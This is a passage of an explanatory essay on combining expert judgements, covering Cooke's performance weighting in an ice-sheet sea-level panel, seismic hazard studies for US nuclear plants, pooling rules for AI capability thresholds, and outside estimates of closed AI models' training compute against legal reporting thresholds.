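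The table compares three ways of pooling the answers for 5 °C in 2100. The figures are in centimetres and leave out about 8 cm that the ice sheets would add at their 2000–2010 rate.

| Pool | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights, independent processes | 12 | 81 | 177 | 86 |
| The eight who passed, equal weights | −1 | 46 | 179 | 63 |
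| The eight who passed, performance weights | −1 | 43 | 170 | 59 |

Only the means are comparable across all the rows, because the first row treats the processes as independent, which makes the range of the total too narrow but does not affect its mean. The choice of which experts to include changed the mean much more than the choice of how to weight them. Removing the twelve experts lowered it by 23 cm, and weighting the remaining eight by performance lowered it by another 4 cm.

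Bamber and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented, and six Americans and two Europeans passed. A cut-off of 0.05 would have left six people. A cut-off of 0.399 would have given the pool its best score on the calibration questions, but only Experts 3 and 14 reached it. Whatever the cut-off, a published figure that gives most of the panel no weight should come with the excluded experts' answers, or at least with the equal-weight result.

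### Does weighting improve the answers?

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 panels that had used the classical model, each with 4 to 77 experts. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the panels' own calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better in all but one of these, and its combined score (calibration times information) was on average 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

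Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts on those 33 panels were statistically accurate. The glaciologists were typical, since six of the 20 would have passed at the usual 5% level. On seven of the 33 panels, even the best expert failed at that level. So an expert's high reputation is weak evidence that their 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. An equal-weight pool usually does better than its members because their narrow intervals lie in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to cover most of the true values.

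Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that these comparisons used the same questions twice, once to set the weights and once to judge them. A method that favors the experts who scored best on a set of questions will look good on those questions, even if the experts scored well by luck. Clemen therefore removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 panels he tried, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same method to larger samples and found a significant advantage for performance weighting among 28 panels, but no significant difference among 40.

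Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and used a coin as an example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert's weight depends on how well their probability fits the tosses, the two get equal weight and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5, which is right. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses contain more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 0.32. The reverse happens when a head is removed. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability, so the pool appears to perform badly even though nothing is wrong with it.

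The example shows that the bias exists, but not how large it is in real panels, where removing one of ten or more questions usually matters less. A better reply is to hold back more questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80% of each panel's questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001. The choice of 80% helped somewhat. When only 20% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in just 19 of the 33 panels, but its advantage was significant at every share from 50% upwards. Cooke invented the method, though the code for the test came from Eggstaff, who with colleagues had found a similar advantage in an earlier set of 62 panels.

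Performance weighting gained much less on questions that had not been used to set the weights. The average ratio of its combined score to that of equal weighting fell from 3.4 to 1.4. The remaining advantage came entirely from information, since the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools but had only about three-quarters of their calibration score.

Whether a much narrower interval is worth slightly worse calibration depends on the decision. Someone who needs a usable range for an engineering calculation may accept that tradeoff. A regulator who wants to know whether a quantity might exceed a threshold far above the best guess has less reason to accept it, because overconfidence makes a crossing look less likely than it is. However, Colson and Cooke report that in Eggstaff's tests the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth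 74% of the time, so its best guesses also seem better.

One of the seven panels in which equal weighting did better was also about ice sheets. It had ten experts and eleven calibration questions. Performance weighting's combined score was about two and a half times that of equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but only 0.88 times on the held-back questions. A single panel with so few questions doesn't show that performance weighting fails for glaciology, but it shows that doing well on the questions used to set the weights doesn't guarantee doing well on others, even in a closely related case. Organisers should run the held-back test on their own panel before they choose the weights.

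### From test questions to the hidden quantity

All of these tests use questions with known answers. Using performance weights to estimate a hidden parameter also requires that people who are good at the calibration questions are good at the target question. Splitting the calibration questions can show that skill at some of them carries over to others, but not that it carries over to estimating the state of West Antarctica in 2300.

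There are reasons to expect performance on the test questions to carry over somewhat to the target questions. Overconfidence is partly a habit, and a person whose intervals for last year's snowfall are far too narrow has probably not learned to allow for error in general. Knowledge of the field also helps with both kinds of question. An expert with a calibration score of 0.00000001 has shown that their 90% intervals are unreliable, and trusting them on a harder question would require a special argument.

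The ice-sheet data suggest that the habit is not very stable, however. The supplement gives each expert's information score on the calibration questions and on all the questions together, most of which were about the future. Across the 20 experts, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.3, even though the second includes the calibration questions. Expert 9 had the fourth-lowest information score on the calibration questions and the highest overall. The expert passed the test with fairly wide intervals and then gave very narrow ones for the quantities of interest. There may have been a good reason for the extra confidence, but the calibration score is not evidence of one, because the expert earned it while answering much more cautiously.

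Experts who passed the test also disagreed widely. Kurowicka and colleagues found that Expert 3's average for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 5 °C was 79 cm, nearly twice Expert 14's 43 cm. The eight experts who passed gave 95th percentiles ranging from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres. Two well-calibrated people can disagree this much if they have different information, so neither has to be wrong. But the calibration questions gave no grounds for choosing between them, and the pooled distribution weights their views according to how each expert did on 16 other questions. A few answers can change those weights considerably. In the 20-question example above, moving two true values from the inner bins to the outer ones can reduce a score from 0.62 to 0.10.

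Errors that arise only under the conditions of the target question are the hardest to detect. An expert may know exactly how fast a glacier flows today and be wrong about what happens when the ice shelf in front of it disappears. If all the experts share the mistake, weighting them differently will not remove it.

In 2012 Bamber and Aspinall used the classical model with an earlier panel to estimate how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 at about 3.5 °C of warming. The median was 29 cm and the 95th percentile 84 cm. The midpoints between the 2018 panel's results for 2 °C and 5 °C, excluding the 8 cm baseline, are about 30 cm and 120 cm. The comparison is crude, and Bamber and colleagues warn that the two panels answered different questions, but the median hardly changed while the 95th percentile rose by almost half. Between the two panels, modellers had begun to include new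 feedbacks, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs at the sea's edge. In 2012 the organisers could not have used questions about measured ice to judge how much room to leave for a process that few models yet included.

A bad calibration score is a good reason to doubt an expert's intervals on the target, but a good score only removes one reason for doubt. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ice-sheet elicitation with language models in *Scalable Delphi*, and they similarly treat accuracy on checkable questions as a necessary condition for a reliable estimator. This supports using a low cut-off to exclude the worst performers, but gives much less support for weighting the others by small differences in score.

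### How close a calibration question has to be

A useful calibration question must come from the experts' own field, because Jolson and Rossow's Delphi study suggested that skill in one field need not carry over to another. The experts must also be unable to recall the answer, or the question tests memory. For this reason, the briefing note for the ice-sheet panel recommended asking about measurements due soon or, as a second choice, unfamiliar combinations of past data.

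A test question from the same field is not enough if it calls for different reasoning. One example in the briefing note, from the 2012 panel, was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost through snowfall and melting in 2009/10. Answering it requires a sense of how much such figures vary from year to year, which is relevant to accumulation and runoff but has little to do with discharge. Yet Kurowicka and colleagues found that discharge from West Antarctica was the component most closely correlated with the total rise in the 5 °C scenario. A test question more relevant to discharge would be how much faster a glacier flowed ten years after it lost its ice shelf, with the experts given data up to the year of the loss.

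Such a question also requires the experts to predict beyond the conditions they have data for. Organisers can test whether performance weighting helps with longer-range predictions by including questions about, for example, one, five and twenty years ahead, setting the weights from the short-range questions, and checking whether those weights improve the long-range answers. This is a harder test than splitting the questions at random, which gives each half a similar mixture of short and long ranges. If the advantage of performance weighting shrinks as the range grows, there is little reason to rely on it for the target, which is further away still.

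The test questions should also be independent of one another, because the chi-square calculation assumes they are. Ten questions about the same glacier in ten successive years are almost the same question asked ten times. An expert with one mistaken belief about that glacier would miss them all and score very poorly, while another might get them all right by knowing a single fact.

How well organisers can meet these conditions depends on the kind of hidden parameter. For a withheld fact such as a model's training compute, they can ask about other models whose figures they know but the experts don't. Experts would reason about both in almost the same way, though companies that release their figures may differ from those that keep them secret. For an unmeasured quantity, organisers can use the unpublished results of similar studies. For the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never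 happened, no question of the same kind has a known answer. Organisers can test the experts on steps that might lead to the catastrophe, but a good score would not show that the experts had thought of all the ways it could happen.

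## Earthquake risk at nuclear plants and the reporting of disagreement

In the 1980s, two research groups used formal expert elicitation to estimate how likely earthquakes were to shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 plant sites for the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), funded by a consortium of nuclear utilities, covered 56 of them. The groups' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer.

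Both groups were estimating an unobservable rate, the yearly probability that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Earthquake records for the region went back about 300 years, but the studies needed probabilities below one in 100,000 a year. According to EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005), the commission's Regulatory Guide 1.165 based its seismic design requirements on the groups' hazard results, published in 1989 and 1994.

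### How one expert could raise the mean

According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Livermore had eleven seismicity experts map the zones where earthquakes start and estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur there. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how the shaking weakens with distance. Livermore then calculated the hazard for all 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert. EPRI used six teams of geoscientists to map the zones and estimate earthquake rates, but a single group of analysts chose and weighted its three ground-motion models.

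According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, Livermore recognised in 1987 that input from its ground-motion expert 5 could dominate the upper percentiles of the results, particularly at rock sites. The analysts McCann and McGuire questioned how this expert had derived a model for the eastern United States from western data.

If all 55 pairs counted equally, expert 5 was in 11 of them, or 20%, so everything above the 85th percentile of the pooled distribution could have come from that one person. A single expert can influence the mean even more. If four experts put the yearly probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 46 in 100,000, the fifth accounts for 92% of the mean, which is 10 in 100,000, while the median is still 1 in 100,000.

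Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, and the revised results give a rough idea of how much the ground-motion experts mattered in the real study. At a ground acceleration of 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, the new ground-motion inputs alone reduced the mean hazard by a factor of between 1 and 10, depending on the site. That range reflects changes by the whole ground-motion panel, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expert 5.

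The new seismicity inputs reduced the mean by a factor of 5, although the seismicity experts hardly changed their preferred values. The explanation lies in what Livermore had asked them. The number of earthquakes $N$ of magnitude $m$ roughly follows

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm$$

and in the 1980s the experts had given separate uncertainties for $a$ and $b$. But the two are correlated. If the line is steeper, it must also start higher to match the small earthquakes that seismologists have already counted. With standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of $\log_{10} N$ is

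$$\sigma_a^2 + m^2\sigma_b^2 - 2m\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

If $\sigma_a = 0.3$ and $\sigma_b = 0.1$, the 95th percentile of $N$ at magnitude 7 is about 18 times the median when the analyst ignores the correlation, but only about 5.5 times the median when the analyst accounts for a $\rho$ of 0.9. The mean of such a skewed distribution also rises with its width. If $N$ follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 4.7 times the median without the correlation and 1.7 times with it. Correcting the mistake therefore cuts the mean by almost two-thirds but leaves the median unchanged.

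In the new interviews, the experts directly estimated earthquake rates at two magnitudes, with bounds, and every expert's uncertainty fell. Together, the new inputs reduced the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The mean and median were still far apart for strong shaking, as Sobel's revised figures for the Arkansas plant show.

| Ground acceleration | Mean yearly probability | Median | 85th percentile | Mean divided by median |
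|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 5.4 × 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 g | 7.3 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 g | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 2.3 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 6.1 |
| 1 g | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 2.1 × 10^-6 | 10 |

If a rule required a plant to withstand any shaking with a yearly probability above 1 in 100,000, this plant would have to withstand 0.5 g under the mean estimate but not under the median.

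The revision brought Livermore's estimates closer to EPRI's, but this doesn't show that EPRI was right. The 1991 working group thought EPRI might have underestimated the uncertainty in its ground-motion models. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that in 2012 a joint government and industry project replaced the earthquake-source models in use since the late 1980s. According to Power Magazine, the commission expected the new model to give higher probabilities for a given level of shaking than earlier models had.

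### The SSHAC guidelines

*Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, by Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy of Livermore's own team, compared the two studies in 289 pages. Neither this nor later work fully explained their differences. In 1993 the commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its seven members chose to write guidance for future studies rather than decide which of the old ones was correct. Their report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such studies differ mainly because of their procedures, so most of its advice concerns the use of experts.

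The committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A *proponent* argues for one model. An *evaluator* decides how much weight each credible model deserves. An *integrator* estimates the distribution that the whole scientific community would arrive at if all its members had seen the same evidence. One person can play several roles, but an evaluator who gives weight only to their own model is acting as a proponent.

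The integrator has to represent the full range of technically supportable views and the relative credibility of each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guidance calls this the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is where the best estimates lie, the body is the shape of the distribution around them, and the range extends to the most extreme defensible values.

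Budnitz and colleagues wanted experts to agree that a combined distribution fairly represented the scientific community. They did not expect the experts to agree on a model, or even on a probability distribution. Agreement on what represented the community proved easier to reach. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one, but they assigned remarkably similar weights to the whole set of models.

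Because the committee aimed to represent the scientific community, it could give outliers less weight. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that a whole region of the country could have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this opinion 20% of the total. If the expert concedes that perhaps one seismologist in a hundred would agree, a weight of 1% represents the community better.

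An expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel may be right. Budnitz and colleagues partly allow for this, because they call such an expert an outlier only if he or she also can't support the opinion with solid data or reasoning, and they want the expert to have every chance to defend it. But the integrator and the other panellists judge that defence, and if they all share a mistaken assumption, an expert who rejects it may look unreasonable to them.

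The guidelines set out four levels of study. At Level 1, a single integrator works mainly from the published literature. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the researchers behind the competing models, and at Level 3 brings them together to argue in person. A Level 4 study has a panel of evaluators, who each give formal estimates that a facilitator combines. At every level, the integrator must document the process and the reasons for the result, and other specialists must review both. For complex issues, Budnitz and colleagues strongly recommend that reviewers follow the study while it is under way. These reviewers lose some independence, but they can object to a badly worded question before the experts answer it.

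### Three ways to pool five answers

The same choice between a mean and a median arises with a panel on AI. Suppose five raters put the probability that a system exceeds a capability threshold at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, and a rule restricts the system if the pooled probability is at least 10%. The rule restricts the system if the estimates are pooled by their mean, which is 14.2%, but not if they are pooled by their median, which is 3%.

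The geometric mean of odds is a common alternative. The odds corresponding to a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so 60% is 1.5 and 1% is about 0.01. With $n$ raters, the pooled odds are

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The pooled odds are 0.055, a probability of 5.2%, so the system again stays unrestricted.

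The table shows what happens if one of the five raters gives a more extreme answer.

| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% | 3% | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| Highest answer raised to 99% | 3% | 11.3% | 22% |
| Lowest answer cut to 0.001% | 3% | 1.4% | 14% |

Neither change affects the median. A high answer raises the mean a lot, but a very low one barely lowers it, because 1% is already close to zero. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, so one rater who is extremely confident that there is no danger can pull it close to zero even when the others disagree. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-person example in which this method pools 0.1% and 50% to about 3%, compared with a mean of about 25%.

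In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue that the right pooling rule depends on how the answers came about. Averaging is correct if each answer follows from a different possible account of the situation, only one account applies, and each answer is weighted by the probability of its account. The geometric mean of odds is correct if, for example, all the raters are repeating the same evidence, since their agreement then adds no evidence.

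Neither rule suits raters who each hold separate evidence. If they started from the same prior probability, and their evidence is independent given the truth, the correct method is to multiply their odds and divide out the prior so that it counts only once. With a prior of 2%, the five answers then combine to 74%, higher than any rater's own answer. The rater at 60% must have seen strong evidence to move so far from 2%, and the other four have little evidence to the contrary. With a prior of 10%, the same answers combine to 0.3%, because four raters have now found evidence that the system is below the threshold. Outsiders who estimate a secret quantity seldom have independent evidence, so multiplying their odds would usually be a mistake. But the calculation shows how much the result can depend on the prior, which panels seldom report.

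Tammet and colleagues also note that different rules often lead to the same decision when the action point is 50%. With that action point, the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds would all leave the system in the example unrestricted. They lead to different decisions in the example because its action point is only 10%.

### Where the action point comes from

An action point of 10% implies a judgement about costs. Let $R$ be the cost of restricting a system that is really below the threshold. Let $D$ be the cost of missing one that is above it, meaning how much worse things go than they would have gone with the restriction. If the probability of being above the threshold is $p$, restricting the system has an expected cost of $(1-p)R$ and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $pD$. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

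$$p > \frac{R}{R+D}$$

The action point is therefore 10% if a missed danger does nine times as much harm as a needless restriction. If the restriction would prevent only half as much harm, $D$ halves and the action point rises to about 18%, above even the mean in the example.

The formula also shows when the choice of pooling rule matters. The mean of 14.2% justifies restriction if a missed danger is more than about 6 times as bad as a needless restriction. The threshold rises to about 18 times with the geometric mean of odds and about 32 times with the median. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad should restrict the system whichever rule is used.

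The mean is arguably the right input if the person deciding thinks each of the five raters is equally likely to have the right account of the situation. The expected loss from leaving the system alone is then the average of the five expected losses, $p_iD$, which is the mean probability times $D$. The median would leave out a one-in-five chance that the danger is probable.

The weak point of this argument is that it gives the fifth rater one-fifth of the weight. The other four answers average 2.75%, so the pooled probability reaches 10% only if the fifth rater gets at least 12.7% of the weight. Under the SSHAC approach, the organisers would ask what fraction of qualified people outside the panel share the fifth rater's view. If the answer is one in a hundred, and the fifth rater is weighted accordingly, the pooled probability is 3.3%. Cooke's calibration scores are another way to set the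 weight.

### Facts, models and the meaning of the question

Before deciding how much weight to give the fifth rater, the organisers should find out why that rater said 60%. The rater may disagree about the facts, perhaps because they have seen a test result that the others haven't. In that case, the organisers should share the result, if they can, and ask everyone again, because an average of the original estimates would include four made without that information.

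All five raters may instead have seen the same test results but use different models of what they imply. The fifth may expect a system that succeeds in a laboratory test to succeed against a defended target too, while the others expect it to usually fail there. Expert 5's ground-motion model raised the similar question of whether western data could describe eastern earthquakes. More discussion may not settle such a dispute, in which case averaging is reasonable if the weights reflect how credible each model is.

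Budnitz and colleagues describe a case in which a fixed weight is too crude. Two experts disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The integrator concludes that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values of the quantity but might be relevant at moderate ones, and draws a combined curve that follows one expert more closely in some places than in others. Because no formula produced the combined curve, the integrator must publish both original curves and explain the choice.

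The raters may also disagree about what the question means. If the fifth counts a system as above the threshold when it succeeds with a person's help, and the others require it to succeed alone, the average of their answers answers neither question. Ground-motion experts can have the same problem when they define the distance to an earthquake differently. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, reports that the experts had different ideas of what counted as a policy action and that misunderstood questions might have affected the results. The answers to Anthropic's survey of its staff on whether a Claude model could replace a junior researcher similarly depend on what "replace" means. The remedy is to rewrite the question and ask it again.

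### Showing the experts separately

Morgan's argument for keeping experts' judgements separate is strongest when the experts disagree about models. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) discusses when combining judgements makes sense and when it doesn't. If experts have different theories of how something works, their average may describe a world that none of them believes in. In the example, no rater gave an answer near 14%. A reader who sees only that number might imagine five moderately worried people, when four think the system is almost certainly below the threshold and one thinks it is probably above. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, makes the related suggestion of working out separately what each expert's judgement implies for the decision.

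With an action point of 10%, four of the five raters' answers imply leaving the system unrestricted and one implies restricting it. The decision therefore depends on whether the fifth rater is right, and it may be worth running a test to find out. If all five answers had been on the same side of 10%, the decision-maker would not have needed to choose between the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds.

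But when separate answers conflict and no test is available, the regulator has no rule for using them. Whoever decides will then weight the experts privately, perhaps by choosing the one whose answer is most convenient. A stated pooling rule at least lets others check the weighting. Combined distributions are also easier to use in longer calculations. With separate answers, a hazard study with 11 seismicity experts and 5 ground-motion experts already has 55 combinations, and a third panel of 10 would make it 550.

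*NUREG-1150*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, pooled its experts' estimates with equal weights. Budnitz and colleagues criticise this requirement because the experts' arguments then play no role in the result. The assessment's charts marked the mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated risk, so readers could see when a few high estimates had pulled the mean far above the median. But readers could not tell from those four numbers whether the experts disagreed with each other or were each unsure. To tell the difference, they would need each expert's own distribution alongside the pooled one.

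Organisers who publish a pooled figure should also choose the pooling rule before they see the answers. If the answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3% and the mean is 14.2%. Anyone who knows that the action point lies between those two figures can then get the decision they want by choosing the median or the mean.

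## Outside estimates of the training compute of closed models

An AI developer knows roughly how much compute it used to train each of its models, whereas nobody knows the true rate of earthquakes. Outsiders have estimated these undisclosed compute figures for years but have seldom learned how close they came. In December 2026, Anthropic provided a partial check when it said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that outside estimates had generally been too high.

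### Who has to report

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A company can calculate the compute of a planned run from its chips and schedule, so the duty can arise before training ends. The provider may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. With that margin, it is uncertain whether a model passes the threshold only if its reported value is between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

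California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

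SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the compute figure, and the EU's AI Act requires them to notify the Commission, not the public. Outsiders who want to know which models these laws cover usually have to estimate training compute.

### Three ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, uses the developer's figure for training compute where there is one. Otherwise it estimates compute from the hardware, the model's design or test scores.

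The hardware method needs the number of chips $n$, the time $t$ for which they ran, their peak speed $F$ and their utilisation $u$, which is the share of the peak speed that they actually reach:

$$C = n \times t \times F \times u$$

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

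$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}$$

Estimates of a closed model's training compute often rely on leaked information. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 30–50% gives between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is entirely above the EU's threshold and below California's. But it accounts only for uncertainty about utilisation and the number of days. If the leak was wrong about the chips, the whole range is wrong. Epoch puts its own GPT-4 estimate in its least certain category.

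The precision of the arithmetic also matters, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. MedBERT's developers trained the medical model on one V100 for a week but didn't say which precision they used, and Epoch notes that this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double its FLOP with the same chips in the same time, and might cross a threshold as a result.

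The second method counts the operations directly. If a model has $N$ parameters and processes $D$ tokens (pieces of words) in training, counting repeats, then

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

For each token, the model's prediction requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so $N$ includes only those active parameters.

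Epoch tried the method on the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2017 paper that introduced it reports 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each. Adding up the operations layer by layer gave 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut formula, with 210 million parameters, gives 9.5 × 10^18, about a third more, mainly because it includes tables of word representations that the model looks up without arithmetic. Those tables are a much smaller share of a large modern model, so the formula is more accurate for those models. Epoch prefers counting operations to the hardware method because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. But companies that keep their compute secret usually keep $N$ and $D$ secret too.

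That leaves test scores. Epoch takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating the score to the logarithm of compute. It then reads the curve backwards for the closed model. If $s$ is the score as a fraction and the fitted curve has constants $a$ and $b$, the estimate is

$$\log_{10} \hat{C} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{s}{1-s} - a\right)$$

Suppose that known models score 30% at 10^24 FLOP and 50% at 10^25. On the same trend, a closed model that scores 70% would have taken 10^26 FLOP, and one that scores 75% about 2 × 10^26. A five-point difference in score can therefore nearly double the estimate. Epoch reduces the resulting errors by combining many benchmarks, checking the fit on scores it has held back, and adding what it knows about the developer's chips. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend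 on compute, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

### The probability behind a best guess

Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the recorded value, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. If utilisation is the only assumption, an estimate still counts as "confident", because the range for utilisation is narrow (30–50%). An estimate based on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time is usually "speculative". The grade describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and amount of data), so it can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

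These intervals are wide compared with the distance between most large models' training compute and a legal threshold. The earlier formula for the exceedance probability shows how much doubt they leave about whether a model is over the threshold, assuming that errors are again normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and that the grade's factor (3, 10 or 31) is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median.

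The table applies this to California's line of 10^26.

| Best guess | Confident (3 times) | Likely (10 times) | Speculative (31 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 10^27 | over 99% | 95% | 86% |

If the best guess from a speculative estimate is twice the threshold, there is still a 37% chance that the model is below the threshold. The best guess would have to be at least 3.1 × 10^27 for 95% confidence that the model crossed the threshold, and at most 3.2 × 10^24 for 95% confidence that it did not. Those two values differ by a factor of almost a thousand, and a speculative estimate between them can't support either conclusion with 95% confidence. With the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, the uncertain range spans a factor of less than two.

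The calculation also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Anthropic's disclosure gave outsiders a reason to question that assumption.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan and McCandlish both gave the compute figure on 4 December 2026. IT之家 reports that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

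The clearest earlier estimate to compare with this is Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 for Opus 4.x, and his revision shows how much such a figure depends on its assumptions. He had supposed that the model had 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained it on 120 tokens for each of them. With $r$ tokens per parameter, the counting formula becomes $C = 6rN^2$, which gives

$$6 \times 120 \times (6.5 \times 10^{11})^2 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

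After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. He changed his hardware assumptions to match, halving the number of chips and assuming that they used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed of the 8-bit arithmetic he had assumed before.

Nesov based his estimate partly on profit, which was weak evidence of the model's size. The cost of producing a token rises with the number of active parameters and falls with utilisation, so profit mostly constrains the ratio of the two. A model with 650 billion active parameters on chips at 65% utilisation costs about as much to run as one with 450 billion at 40%. But at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute rises with the square of the number of active parameters, so the larger model takes about twice as much compute to train. The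 profit was therefore compatible with estimates on either side of the legal threshold.

The revised figure does not prove that the original estimate was wrong by a factor of four. Nesov looked for assumptions that would put the model below 10^26, and other assumptions might have worked equally well. The true figure could be much lower. If it is near 7.3 × 10^25, the original estimate's error is larger than Epoch's confident band allows but well within its likely band.

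Epoch's estimates are harder to check against the disclosure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database with an estimate above 10^26, so Epoch had not prematurely placed an earlier Claude model above that threshold. McCandlish's remark was about outside estimates in general. It supports the view that people tended to overestimate Claude's training compute, but we can't use it to work out how often each estimator did so or by how much.

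### What the disclosure leaves open

Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows Anthropic's strongest models to be above 10^26. He thought Mythos and Fable were possibly above that threshold, Opus 5.5 was probably above it, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. McCandlish's statement rules out only the view that nearly all the frontier models were above the threshold. Small models such as Haiku 5.5, which are expected to be below it, also count towards "most".

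Several releases can also come from one training run, because companies can continue training an existing model and release the result under a new number. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI do this. If five releases came from one run, a claim about "most models" could describe very few independent decisions about how much compute to use.

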